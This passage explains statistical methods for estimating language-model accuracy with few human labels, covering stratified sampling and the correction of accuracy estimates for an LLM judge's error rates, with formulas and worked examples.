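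where a is overall accuracy. The terms in brackets are uncertainty and resolution from Murphy's split of the Brier score. In the example they are 0.16 and 0.04, so the variance is a quarter lower than with simple random sampling. The typical error falls from 4.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and 75 stratified labels are as good as 100 random ones.

Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, where its true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points when they divided the labels in proportion to group size and 4.56 when they gave each group the same number, which put many labels in small groups. Simple random sampling is the better baseline for the proportional audit. Its error would be about 2.8 points, so proportional stratifying needed about a fifth fewer labels for the same error.

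Sample agreement can also define the groups, but this may save few labels. In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's study of financial questions, dividing labels in proportion to group size would have saved only about 9% of them, because nearly all the answers were in the high-agreement group.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge model can mark far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the evaluated model's accuracy is a, the judge's overall acceptance rate is q = s·a + f·(1 − a), so

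a = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong answers and 66% of all answers, accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. This estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates, which have to be estimated from human labels. If the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers instead of 30%, accuracy is 52%.

Sometimes a developer can only set limits on those rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive the range of possible accuracies from such limits, without assuming independent errors. If the judge accepts at least 90% of right answers and rejects at least 70% of wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 66% means accuracy is between 51% and 73%. With several judges, recording which of them accepted each answer, not just how many did, can narrow the range. In a test with three models that labelled toxic comments, this roughly halved its width.

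Choi and colleagues asked when a judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision. They tested 56 pairings of an evaluated model and a judge. Only six saved labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions include images. Even these results assume unlimited free judgements and an ideal division of the human labels.

A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. A judge that accepts every answer from a model with 84% accuracy is right 84% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best pairing, with GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, needed about 31% fewer labels than direct checking.

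This comparison is unfavourable to judges because it uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If people label a random sample of the evaluated model's answers, the same labels also provide a direct estimate of its accuracy. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, analyse estimates that use both kinds of information. When judge labels are plentiful, the variance is approximately

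a(1 − a)(1 − ρ²) / n

where n is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.385, so the judge could save up to 38% of the human labels. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the same judge would need 53% more labels than a direct check.

Shen and colleagues also propose a method for cases with very few labels. It uses those labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the accuracy and error rates within those ranges that best fit all the data. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Applying it separately to groups defined by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

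The ranges make the estimate more stable but can bias it if they exclude the true error rates. The gains were largest when there were few labels. Shen and colleagues prove that if the ranges are replaced with fixed values that are slightly wrong, the unrestricted method does better once there are enough labels.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Developers of the most capable models are the most likely to face this limit, because they may have no stronger model to use as a judge.
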